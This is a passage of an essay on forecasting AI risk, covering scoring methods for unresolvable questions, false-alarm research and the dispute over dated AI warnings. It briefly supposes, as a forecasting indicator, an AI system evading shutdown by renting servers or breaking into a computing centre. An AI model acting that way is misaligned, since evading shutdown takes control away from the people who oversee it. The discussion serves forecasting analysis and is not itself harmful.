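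Each figure is a separate median, so the rows don't have to satisfy the averaging rule. The researchers also calculated the "if no" figures from participants' other answers instead of asking for them.

The METR question would narrow the gap between the groups the most, but only by about 5%. Nobody forecast what they would believe after seeing the results of several indicators, so the combined effect is unknown. If ten indicators each removed 5% of the remaining gap, together they would close about 40% of the original gap, but real indicators would overlap because many of them concern the same AI systems.

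Part of the difficulty is that the sceptics started so low. A positive finding from METR would raise the median sceptic's forecast tenfold but still leave it 24 percentage points below the worried group's.

For each group, the most informative indicator was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would not change their minds at all if the safety researchers did. If every superforecaster waits for the median superforecaster to change, none of them will, even though it can be sensible to follow colleagues who have presumably seen new evidence.

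The two sides may also have pictured different events when they answered. An AI system that evades shutdown "in the wild" might have rented servers from several companies, or it might have broken into a secure computing centre. Rosenberg and colleagues note that someone who thinks dangerous AI is very unlikely may expect most "yes" outcomes to be technicalities, while a worried person imagines something alarming. Both can then do what they promised in 2030 and still disagree about which events their promises covered.

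Eight weeks of discussion changed few minds. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts, but three of the six cited growing government and public attention to AI. Results were less one-sided in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents on joint research. About 34% of respondents reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% that they had not, and 41% that it was complicated.

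### Reputational bets and scorecards

An agreement about indicators is useful only if people honour it, and the hedgehogs in Tetlock's earlier research changed just 19% as much as they should have after a wrong forecast. Tetlock and colleagues propose that rival schools of thought negotiate "Bayesian reputational bets" on the issues that divide them, with "Lakatosian scorecards" as an incentive to honour them. The scorecards are named after Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science who judged research programmes partly by whether they predicted new facts or only explained away their failures.

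The forecasters could make such a bet on the invented warning sign. If the sign has not appeared by 2030, the worried forecaster must lower their forecast from 20% to 10%. If they lower it only to 18%, the scorecard records that they made a fifth of the promised change. The worried forecaster also loses some credibility. They gave the sign's absence a 60% chance and the sceptic gave it 90%, so a reader who had trusted both equally should now give the worried forecaster 40% of the weight and the sceptic 60%.

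Schools could avoid any risk by betting only on indicators to which both sides give the same probability. Readers should therefore check how much each school stood to lose before giving it credit for its record.

News that arrives before the deadline can justify a smaller change than the forecaster promised, but the forecaster can also use it as an excuse for changing too little. Fair scoring would require the forecaster to publish each revision when the news arrives, before anyone knows how the bet will turn out. Even then, the score would only show whether the forecaster kept to the 10%, which may have been the wrong number to begin with.

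### Predicting another group's forecast

Reciprocal scoring needs no early indicator. Karger and colleagues describe a procedure with four steps:

1. Recruit forecasters with strong records and divide them into groups that cannot communicate.
2. Ask both groups the same question, such as how many people pandemics will kill in the next century.
3. Calculate the median answer in each group.
4. Pay each forecaster according to how close their answer is to the other group's median.

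A forecaster who expects the other group to research the question well and without bias will expect its median forecast to be near the truth, so the forecaster's best guess at that median is also their best guess at the truth.

The payment alone does not guarantee that anyone does the research. In one of the paper's examples, three forecasters win a prize only if they all give the same number of pandemic deaths. They could all answer 0, all answer 100 million after a quick search, or all answer 500 million after serious research, and in each case nobody could gain by being the only one to change their answer. If everyone knows that one of the three always does the serious research, the only stable answer is 500 million. This assumes that careful research leads everyone to the same number, whether or not that number is right.

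Forecasters also have a reason to ignore what only they know. Lehmann illustrates this with a game in which two players win by giving a picture the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx" than "Iberian lynx", since the other player probably won't know the species.

Karger and colleagues propose using large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of information, the team will miss it only 0.5% of the time. But if each has a 1% chance, the team will miss it about 61% of the time. The remedy therefore fails for the rarest knowledge, which may be what forecasters most need for long-range questions.

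The paper's mathematical model shows how strongly the prize can pull a forecast. A forecaster loses something for being far from the truth, with weight α, and something for being far from the others' average, with weight π. If both losses are squared distances, the best answer is

forecast = (α × own estimate of the truth + π × expected average of the others) / (α + π)

The model assumes that everyone's information is unbiased, so forecasters expect others to report the same probability they believe themselves, and they report honestly. Suppose instead that someone believes the chance of a disaster is 10% but expects the others to say 4%. If the prize matters three times as much to them as the truth, they will report the weighted average, 5.5%. A larger prize would encourage more effort but also more conformity.

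### Two experiments with reciprocal scoring

To test the method on questions with answers, Karger and colleagues analysed forecasts that 1,284 people made online in early June 2021. The ten questions asked for quantities on 30 June, such as COVID-19 cases in India, the oil price and the temperature in Sydney. The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups with different rules for winning one of five $100 prizes, and added 17 superforecasters for comparison:

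| Group | Prizes went to | Error of central forecasts | Error over the full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | People drawn at random | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Brier | People closest to the real outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal | People closest to the superforecasters' answers | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | People closest to the real outcomes | −0.87 | −0.82 |

The errors are medians, in standard deviations from the control group's mean, so lower is better. Reciprocal scoring clearly beat having no incentive. It matched Brier scoring on the main measure, people's central forecasts (p = 0.40), but did slightly worse when the researchers included the high and low ends of people's ranges (p = 0.03).

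This is encouraging, but the experiment was easier than the real task. Lehmann observes that the participants were predicting the forecasts of a separate panel of superforecasters instead of those of another group like their own. The researchers scored that panel against real outcomes, so the target was tied to the truth in a way that neither group's forecasts would be on a question about 2100.

The second experiment, in the summer of 2020, was closer to the intended use. Two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters spent two weeks estimating how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams did not communicate, but they ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83. They expected the largest benefit from combining a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, which they thought would prevent more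 than 40,000 deaths in 2020. Later research supported their view that banning gatherings of more than 50 people would have little effect, but several studies found only weak evidence that stay-at-home orders worked.

Nobody can check most of those estimates, because they concern policies the US did not adopt. The forecasts that assumed no new policy turned out to be much too low. The combined median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the reported total was just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September.

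Reciprocal scoring would have rewarded this shared error. If the other team's median was also near 280,000, someone who correctly forecast 379,000 would have been about 99,000 away from the number used to decide their prize. The two teams had access to the same epidemiological models and news, so their agreement was weak evidence that they were right.

In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they always gave their exact beliefs. The other seven said their forecasts sometimes differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average. So deliberate gaming was probably a smaller problem than honest forecasters making the same mistake.

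### Why predicting opinions is not predicting extinction

The 2022 persuasion tournament also tested how well participants could predict each other's views. The Forecasting Research Institute found that those who predicted best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This pattern could easily arise if people assume that others think roughly as they do, so it may not mean that the best judges are the least worried.

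Suppose the median forecast of extinction is 1%, and each participant's guess at that median is halfway between 1% and their own forecast. Someone who forecasts 1% guesses the median exactly. Someone at 0.2% guesses 0.6%, an error of 0.4 percentage points, while someone at 9% guesses 5%, an error of 4 points. People with low forecasts score best whether the true risk is 0.1% or 20%, because the scores don't depend on the true risk.

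There is some evidence that this happened. In their 2025 paper on the tournament, Karger and colleagues report that people who strongly believed in AI risk overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts. That shows they misjudged the other participants, which is a different mistake from misjudging AI.

Predicting other people takes some skill, which might go along with good judgment in general. If it does, the participants with the best short-run accuracy should also be less worried, but the tournament found no clear sign of that.

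A better test would ask forecasters to predict the views of each school of thought separately. *Reciprocal Scoring* describes work by Scoblic and colleagues, who identified four schools of thought on China and argued that the best forecasters would be able to predict what each would say. In a version for AI, sceptics would predict the worried group's forecasts and the worried group would predict the sceptics', so nobody could win just by sharing the majority's opinion. The results would show who understands the debate, which would help people choose whom to read.

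In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend supplementing ordinary accuracy scores with measures of this kind. They also propose testing whether forecasters can predict which questions and explanations their peers will find most informative. Using these measures as a supplement is reasonable, provided that nobody treats a high score as evidence about the size of the risk.

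### Using a crowd's estimate in place of the outcome

Proxy scoring also relies on other people's forecasts, but it treats them as a rough measurement of the truth. The simplest version replaces the outcome in the Brier score with a crowd's estimate, c:

proxy score = (p − c)²

If A gives an event 30%, B gives it 5% and the crowd's average is 20%, A scores 0.01 and B scores 0.0225, so A wins. If the crowd's average had been 10%, B would have won.

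Write q for the true chance. If the crowd's errors average out to zero and are unrelated to the forecaster's own answer, the expected proxy score is

(p − q)² + the variance of the crowd's errors

The second term is the same for everybody, so honest forecasts get the best expected score, as they do under the Brier score, and comparisons between forecasters are unbiased. The grader has to leave each forecaster's own answer out of the crowd, or the forecaster's errors will be correlated with the crowd's. But if the crowd is 10 points too low on average, the answer that scores best is also 10 points too low.

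When the condition holds, proxy scores can identify the better forecaster much sooner than real outcomes can. An event with a true chance of 20% is scored as either 0 or 1, so the outcome has a standard deviation of 40 percentage points around that chance. If the crowd's errors have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, scoring against the crowd cuts the noise in a comparison between A and B to a quarter. A grader then needs only a sixteenth as many questions, perhaps 25 instead of 400.

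That saving depends on the crowd making independent errors on different questions. If the crowd underestimates AI on all of them, extra questions will make the grader more confident in the wrong forecaster. The tournament's crowd did underestimate AI on the four benchmark and Olympiad questions, and a proxy score would have penalised anyone who correctly expected better results.

There is little experimental evidence so far. Lehmann cites a 2025 study by Atanasov and colleagues in which proxy scoring and Brier scoring improved forecasts of unlikely events by about the same amount over simply asking people. In another study, people who earned more for being close to the median forecast predicted the box office revenue of Australian films better than random guessing. The same people were much more accurate on questions where the researchers compared their answers with the real revenue, but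 those questions may have been easier.

### Correcting for a crowd that is sometimes wrong

The surrogate scoring rules of Liu and Chen start from a yes-or-no stand-in for the outcome, such as a crowd's verdict, and correct for how often it is wrong. Let m be the chance that the stand-in is "no" when the true answer is yes, and f the chance that it is "yes" when the true answer is no. Let S₁ and S₀ be the ordinary scores the forecast would get if the event did or did not happen. The surrogate score is

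- if the stand-in is "yes": [(1 − f)S₁ − mS₀] / (1 − m − f)
- if the stand-in is "no": [(1 − m)S₀ − fS₁] / (1 − m − f)

For example, suppose m is 20% and f is 10%. A forecast of 30% has an ordinary Brier score of 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it does not. Its surrogate score is about 0.604 if the stand-in is "yes" and 0.033 if it is "no". If the event is going to happen, the stand-in will be "yes" 80% of the time, so the average surrogate score is 0.8 × 0.604 + 0.2 × 0.033, or 0.49, the same as the ordinary score. If the event is not going to happen, the same calculation gives 0.09.

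The surrogate score is therefore unbiased, although it can be far off on any one question. To be unbiased, it requires the grader to know both of the stand-in's error rates, which must add up to less than 1. The stand-in's mistakes must also be unrelated to the forecaster's answer once the true answer is fixed.

A grader can estimate the error rates from similar questions with known answers, but nobody has resolved questions about human extinction. Suppose crowds tend to dismiss unprecedented events, so that m is really 60%, and the grader still uses 20%. If the event is going to happen, a forecast of 30% will score about 0.26 on average and a forecast of 70% about 0.32. The grader will prefer the 30% forecast even though it is worse, and collecting more crowd verdicts with the same flaw won't help.

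Forecasters also have to understand how their answers affect their rewards, or the incentive will not work. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for rewarding answers that nobody can check and concluded that none could yet be recommended for science, policy or business, mainly because most are too complicated to explain to the people answering.

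## Public credibility after a miss and how to correct the record

Most people who hear a public forecast never see it scored. They remember roughly what the forecaster said and how certain they sounded, and later they hear whether the event happened. A forecaster can therefore lose much more or much less trust after a miss than they deserve to. Bayes' rule gives the deserved loss. For example, when a milestone that forecaster A had given a 30% chance did not arrive, a reader's confidence that A was calibrated should have fallen only from 50% to 44%. Only experiments and surveys can measure the actual loss, and many of them concern warnings about dangerous weather, where false alarms are common.

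### What false alarms do to the next warning

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied warnings by making people in a laboratory expect something unpleasant. In an early experiment by Hess and Breznitz, *Termination of a stressful task reduces fear of an approaching shock*, 96 people waited six minutes for an electric shock they could not avoid, while the researchers used heart rate to measure their fear. Breznitz later studied what happens when the danger never comes, and reported in *Cry Wolf* (1984) that false alarms had a fairly strong and reliable effect on how people reacted to later threats. He deliberately used intense threats to make the effect stand out from differences between people, so the results may not apply to milder warnings.

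Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, measured decisions instead of fear. In each of 100 rounds, students chose between paying a fixed cost and risking a loss of 100 tokens. The chance of the loss changed every round and averaged 50%. When the cost was 75 tokens, paying made sense only if the chance was above 75%, so a forecast above that level worked as an alarm. The researchers gave four groups of 30 students different information:

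| What students saw | Paid when the chance was above 75% | Took the risk when it was below 75% |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 22% | 77% |
| A recommendation | 62% | 86% |
| The probability | 88% | 81% |
| Both | 82% | 83% |

Recommendations worked slightly better when the right choice was to carry on as usual, but probabilities were much better at getting people to act on an alarm. False alarms explain part of the difference. In Bolton and Katok's statistical model, ten more wrong forecasts lowered the odds that a student would act on an alarm by about 42% if the student saw probabilities, and by about 61% if the student saw only recommendations.

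That loss was undeserved, because the recommendations were the best possible advice on average and the researchers had told the students so. In a follow-up with 118 students, the researchers also explained how they worked out each recommendation, but found little evidence that the explanation could replace giving the probability.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, had participants decide whether to salt a town's roads before a cold night. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015) reports that 354 people took part. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no significant difference to whether they followed the advice, but adding a probability to the forecast improved both their compliance and their decisions.

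False alarms may lead to more deaths. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared areas of the United States by their false-alarm ratio, the share of tornado warnings not followed by a tornado. Between 1986 and 2004, a tornado in an area whose ratio was one standard deviation higher killed 12–29% more people and injured 14–32% more, other things being equal. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, almost 80% of warnings in Birmingham, Alabama, were false before the deadly tornado season of 2011. The local forecaster James Spann has no doubt that those false alarms killed people.

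Simmons and Sutter had to infer people's behaviour from casualties. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues surveyed households within a month of each warning and asked what they had done. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take any protective action. A ten-percentage-point increase in the false-alarm ratio was associated with about 18% lower odds of taking action.

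Yet the same people hardly seemed to notice the false alarms. About 65% rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a scale of 1 to 10, although more than half of the warnings in most areas were false alarms. After adjustment for other factors, a county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict its residents' ratings. People may react to particular false alarms without keeping count, or counties with many false alarms may differ in some other way. Trainor and colleagues urge caution, and several earlier studies of hurricanes and floods found no effect. The evidence that false alarms weaken later warnings is therefore suggestive for tornadoes but mixed overall.

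People mean different things by "false alarm". About 41% of respondents described a warning that was reasonable but did not come true, while 35% described one that nobody should have issued, and some of them spoke of lies. People are sometimes right to lose trust, because an alarm that often sounds for reasons unrelated to the danger carries less information. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* reports that residents of Carnation, Washington, stopped evacuating after repeated false alarms about a dam.

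### How listeners judge confident speakers

A speaker who makes an error loses more trust if they sounded certain. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) showed this in two experiments in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*. The Psychologist describes one in which 103 participants judged two witnesses, one confident and one uncertain, who disagreed about a car accident. At first the participants found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had made a mistake about their own activities earlier that day, they found the uncertain one more credible.

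This is roughly what Bayes' rule requires, since a mistake counts more against someone who claimed to be nearly certain. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney ran two further experiments with opposing witnesses and found that whom people believed depended on whether a witness's confidence matched their accuracy, not on confidence or accuracy alone.

The results are reassuring for forecasters who give honest probabilities, but only if the audience remembers those probabilities. Participants heard the testimony and learned of the error in a single session, whereas a newspaper reader may remember the year in a forecast long after forgetting the probability. Confidence also makes a forecaster more credible until the error comes to light, which can take a decade for a ten-year forecast.

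In *The Effects of Consistency among Simultaneous Forecasts on Weather-Related Decisions*, Su, Burgeno and Joslyn measured how much trust changes after a single outcome. In their study, 349 students advised schools on whether to close for snow, using forecasts that were exactly right half the time. On a six-point scale, average trust was 3.51 after an accurate forecast and 2.40 after an inaccurate one. Students who tracked the whole record would have had little reason to change their trust so much after each outcome, though some may have been rating the individual forecast instead of its source.

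Su and colleagues also cite earlier research in which inaccurate forecasts continued to damage trust even after accuracy improved. Changing a forecast before the event also reduced trust, but by much less than being wrong did. So a public forecaster who has changed their mind should say so before the deadline. These were weather forecasts covering a few days, however, and a forecaster who revises a date for AI every few months may frustrate the audience more.

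### Why a good warning usually comes to nothing

People should sometimes act on a warning that will probably prove false. The students in Bolton and Katok's game would have earned the most on average by following a simple rule, which is to act when

probability × harm > cost of acting

Suppose a factory owner can move the stock upstairs for $10,000, and a flood would otherwise destroy $200,000 worth of it. Moving it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a flood is above 5%. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance on 100 separate occasions and is right about the odds, the owner can expect these results:

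| Policy | Cost of moving stock | Flood damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | $0 | $2 million | $2 million |
| Act on every warning | $1 million | $0 | $1 million |

Acting on every warning halves the losses, even though 90 of the 100 warnings are false alarms. An owner who receives ten such warnings has a 35% chance of seeing no flood after any of them, and may conclude that the forecaster is an alarmist.

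*False Alarms and Near Misses* (Mackie, 2023), a briefing note from University College London's Warning Research Centre, compares a properly constructed warning to fire insurance. People do not think buying insurance was a mistake just because the house did not burn down.

Forecasters can defend a miss by pointing to the probability they gave only if they stated it beforehand. Someone who said that a river would flood cannot claim afterwards that they meant one chance in ten, because anyone could excuse any failed prediction that way. The probability also has to be prominent enough for the audience to notice it.

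Even a forecaster who did state the 10% should lose some trust if the warnings keep failing. Suppose a listener thinks the forecaster's 10% warnings are equally likely to come true 10% of the time or only 1% of the time. One failure lowers the listener's confidence in the 10% rate from 50% to 48%, but ten failures in a row lower it to 28%.

Someone deciding whether to issue a warning also has to consider the later warnings that people may ignore. If each false alarm does a further $10,000 of damage in this way, the flood warning is worthwhile only if

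$200,000 × p > $10,000 + $10,000 × (1 − p)

where p is the chance of a flood. The threshold rises from 5% to about 9.5%, so the 10% warning is barely worth issuing. Simmons and Sutter's results suggest that this cost can be large in practice. False alarms had about as much effect on casualties as the amount of notice people got, so the US National Weather Service probably could not save lives by catching more tornadoes at the price of more false alarms.

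The rule is harder to apply to human extinction. The harm is so large that even a tiny probability seems to justify almost any sacrifice, and no number of failed warnings would then count against the person issuing them. The rule also assumes that acting prevents the harm. A policy that removes only a tenth of the risk is worth only a tenth as much as one that removes all of it, and a policy that increases the risk is worth nothing. People worried about AI have proposed policies that conflict with each other, so at least some of them may be ineffective or harmful. A 10% chance of disaster is therefore a good reason to look for precautions, but not enough to justify a particular one.

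### The dispute over dated AI warnings

AI 2027 expressed uncertainty beforehand. According to Kokotajlo, a footnote on the scenario's front page said that the authors' medians were somewhat later than 2027. But far more people saw the year in the title than saw the footnote.

Yudkowsky has said that the title gave up credibility in 2027 for short-term attention, and that this harmed other people who were being more cooperative. This is a serious objection because if 2027 passes quietly, many people will distrust anyone who warns about AI, including those who never gave a date.

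Kokotajlo replied that the group would probably have chosen another title if Yudkowsky had complained before publication, and Yudkowsky conceded that staying silent might have been a mistake. In hindsight, Kokotajlo thought "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been better. Others defended the title because it summarised the scenario and attracted attention that a vaguer one would not have. One participant thought the title would matter little, because nobody would hold it against the authors if AI was obviously transforming the world by the end of 2027, and calling the scenario "AI 2029" would not have spared them criticism if it was not.

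Progress in 2026 has made the first possibility more likely than it seemed when they had this argument. But the title could still damage credibility if AI advances quickly in 2027 without reaching superintelligence, because critics will be able to quote the year without the paragraph needed to explain it.

Leaving out dates is also a problem, because a forecaster's remarks can still imply a forecast that no one can score. Yudkowsky has mostly declined to give dates, but one critic pointed out that he had made a bet about 2030 and had once suggested that young children might not live to see kindergarten. The critic thought that people who had published explicit dates around 2050 deserved some credit for pushing back against very early dates, even if 2050 turned out to be too late.

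In 2025, a LessWrong user suggested in a forum post that readers frightened by AI consider calming down if little had changed by 2028. This is sensible advice for anyone who became frightened because of the predicted dates. Years of alarm are exhausting, and if the best-known forecasts fail, readers have reason to doubt whatever brought those forecasts to their attention. One participant in the discussion added that most people treat a 10% chance of disaster as either nothing to worry about or a certainty, so publicising such a scenario may lead them to expect it.

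The same participant wondered whether AI 2027's early date was sincere or chosen to scare people. Kokotajlo answered that it was sincere, and that he now put the chance at 50% by the end of 2028. This is a good answer to the charge of manipulation, but a sincere forecast can still be a bad one. Another participant, whose median was 2030–2032, would not feel relieved in 2028, because the danger would then be only a few years away. Whether a quiet 2027 should reassure someone therefore depends on what they believed beforehand.

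Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, defended the attention early dates receive, because the scenarios in which AI arrives soonest are the ones that require action now. But he also expected many people to conclude that forecasters had been confident about those dates, and he wanted equally detailed scenarios with later dates. Publishing both would be a good way to show the uncertainty without asking anyone to hide an early forecast.

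Stuart Russell, a computer scientist whose interview Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* introduces, says that the case for concern never rested on AI being imminent. If it takes 20 years to learn how to control a superintelligent system, a society that expects one in 2045 should already be working on the problem. A missed date in 2027 would not affect that argument, but it would weaken the case for emergency measures that only make sense if the danger is a year or two away.

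Another defence is that people worried about AI have made very few specific predictions of catastrophe that later failed. In late 2024 one writer asked on Twitter for examples and received none that qualified. For instance, Hinton had said in 2023 that AI smarter than people might arrive in 5 to 20 years, so nobody could call that forecast a failure until 2043. Critics had often mistaken a proposal to regulate AI above a certain level of computing power for a prediction that such systems would be catastrophic.

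This shows that the accusation of crying wolf often lacks evidence, but it is a weak test of anyone's judgment because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and many of them already agreed with the writer. People who give no deadline also cannot make a prediction that fails. The writer did find real mistakes, such as proposed thresholds that were far too low, and accepted that the accusation would become fair if AI capable of disempowering humanity had not emerged within ten years.

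Some people argue that those who worried about AI have usually been right. A journalist who wrote in 2015 that concern about AI was distracting philanthropists from global poverty has since said that this was plainly wrong. The people he had doubted took AI seriously when it barely worked, and it became as important as they had expected. They deserve considerable credit, especially compared with the institutions that ignored it. But their being right about how capable AI would become is much weaker evidence about whether it will kill everyone.

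All these arguments treat "people worried about AI" as a single forecaster, but how much trust each person should lose depends on what that person said. If 2027 passes without superintelligence, someone who promised it that year should lose a lot of trust, someone who gave it 20% should lose very little, and someone who gave no date should neither gain nor lose any. The public is unlikely to track these differences, so each forecaster benefits when the others state their odds clearly.

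### How to correct a forecast in public

A forecaster can narrow the gap between the deserved and the actual loss by publishing a correction. It should have six parts:

1. Quote the original forecast, with its date and any probability.
2. State the verdict and the score, next to the score of a baseline.
3. Name the most likely cause of the miss, with the evidence for it, or say that the cause is unknown.
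4. Publish the new distribution, including both the mode and the median.
5. Say what evidence would change the new forecast, and by how much.
6. Give the date of the next review.

The first two parts let readers check the verdict. Quoting the original forecast matters most when the press has shortened it, and a correction that begins with the forecaster's own paraphrase invites suspicion. Giving both the mode and the median prevents the confusion newspapers created over AI 2027.

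Some research supports explaining why a forecast missed. Breznitz was studying in the 1980s whether such explanations could restore credibility. Mackie concludes that people usually respond just as readily to the next warning if they understand why the last one was a false alarm, though repeated false alarms are more damaging. An explanation should also include a probability, because Bolton and Katok's students gained little from hearing how the researchers had arrived at their advice and much more from seeing the probability.

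Forecaster A could publish the following correction in January 2027. The wording and the test it mentions are invented:

> In January 2025 I wrote: "I give the milestone a 30% chance by the end of 2026 and a 60% chance by the end of 2030." It did not happen by the end of 2026. My Brier score on that question is 0.09, and a forecast based on the recent trend would have done better, at 0.04. Spending and test results grew about as fast as I expected, so I think the miss was mostly chance, and I have changed my forecast only by ruling out the years that have passed. My most likely year is now 2027, my median is 2033, and I give a 43% chance by the end of 2030. I think there is a 40% chance that an AI system will pass the qualifying test by the end of 2027. I will raise the 43% to about 64% if one does and lower it to about 29% if none does. I will review this forecast in January 2028, whatever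 happens.

The numbers are consistent, since 0.4 × 64% + 0.6 × 29% is 43%. A also admits doing worse than a simple baseline, which readers would otherwise have to discover for themselves. As with a reputational bet, readers can check a year later whether A kept the promise about the test.

An evasive version, also invented, might read:

> Two years ago I said the milestone could be very close, and events have largely supported that. Several teams came remarkably near, which few people would have expected at the time. I always stressed that exact dates are hard to predict. I'm still confident that we will get there sooner than most people think.

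Every sentence in it could be true, but "could be just around the corner" has replaced the 30%, and the forecaster never admits that the milestone did not arrive. The claim that several teams came close is the "it nearly happened" excuse, made without evidence. Readers also cannot tell whether the forecast for 2030 has changed. The last sentence contains no date, so nobody can ever show it was wrong.

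Journalists will shorten even a good correction, so its opening should make sense by itself. For example, it could begin, "Forecaster A gave the milestone a 30% chance of happening by the end of 2026. It did not happen, and A's median forecast is now 2033." The correction should also appear wherever the original forecast did, and the original should stay online unchanged, with a link to the correction.

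Forecasters who gave no probability, like Amodei in his prediction about code, cannot add one afterwards. The most useful thing they can do is attach a probability to their next prediction.

Forecasters can also help keep their published reviews from being selective by choosing the review dates before they know the results and reporting hits in the same format as misses.
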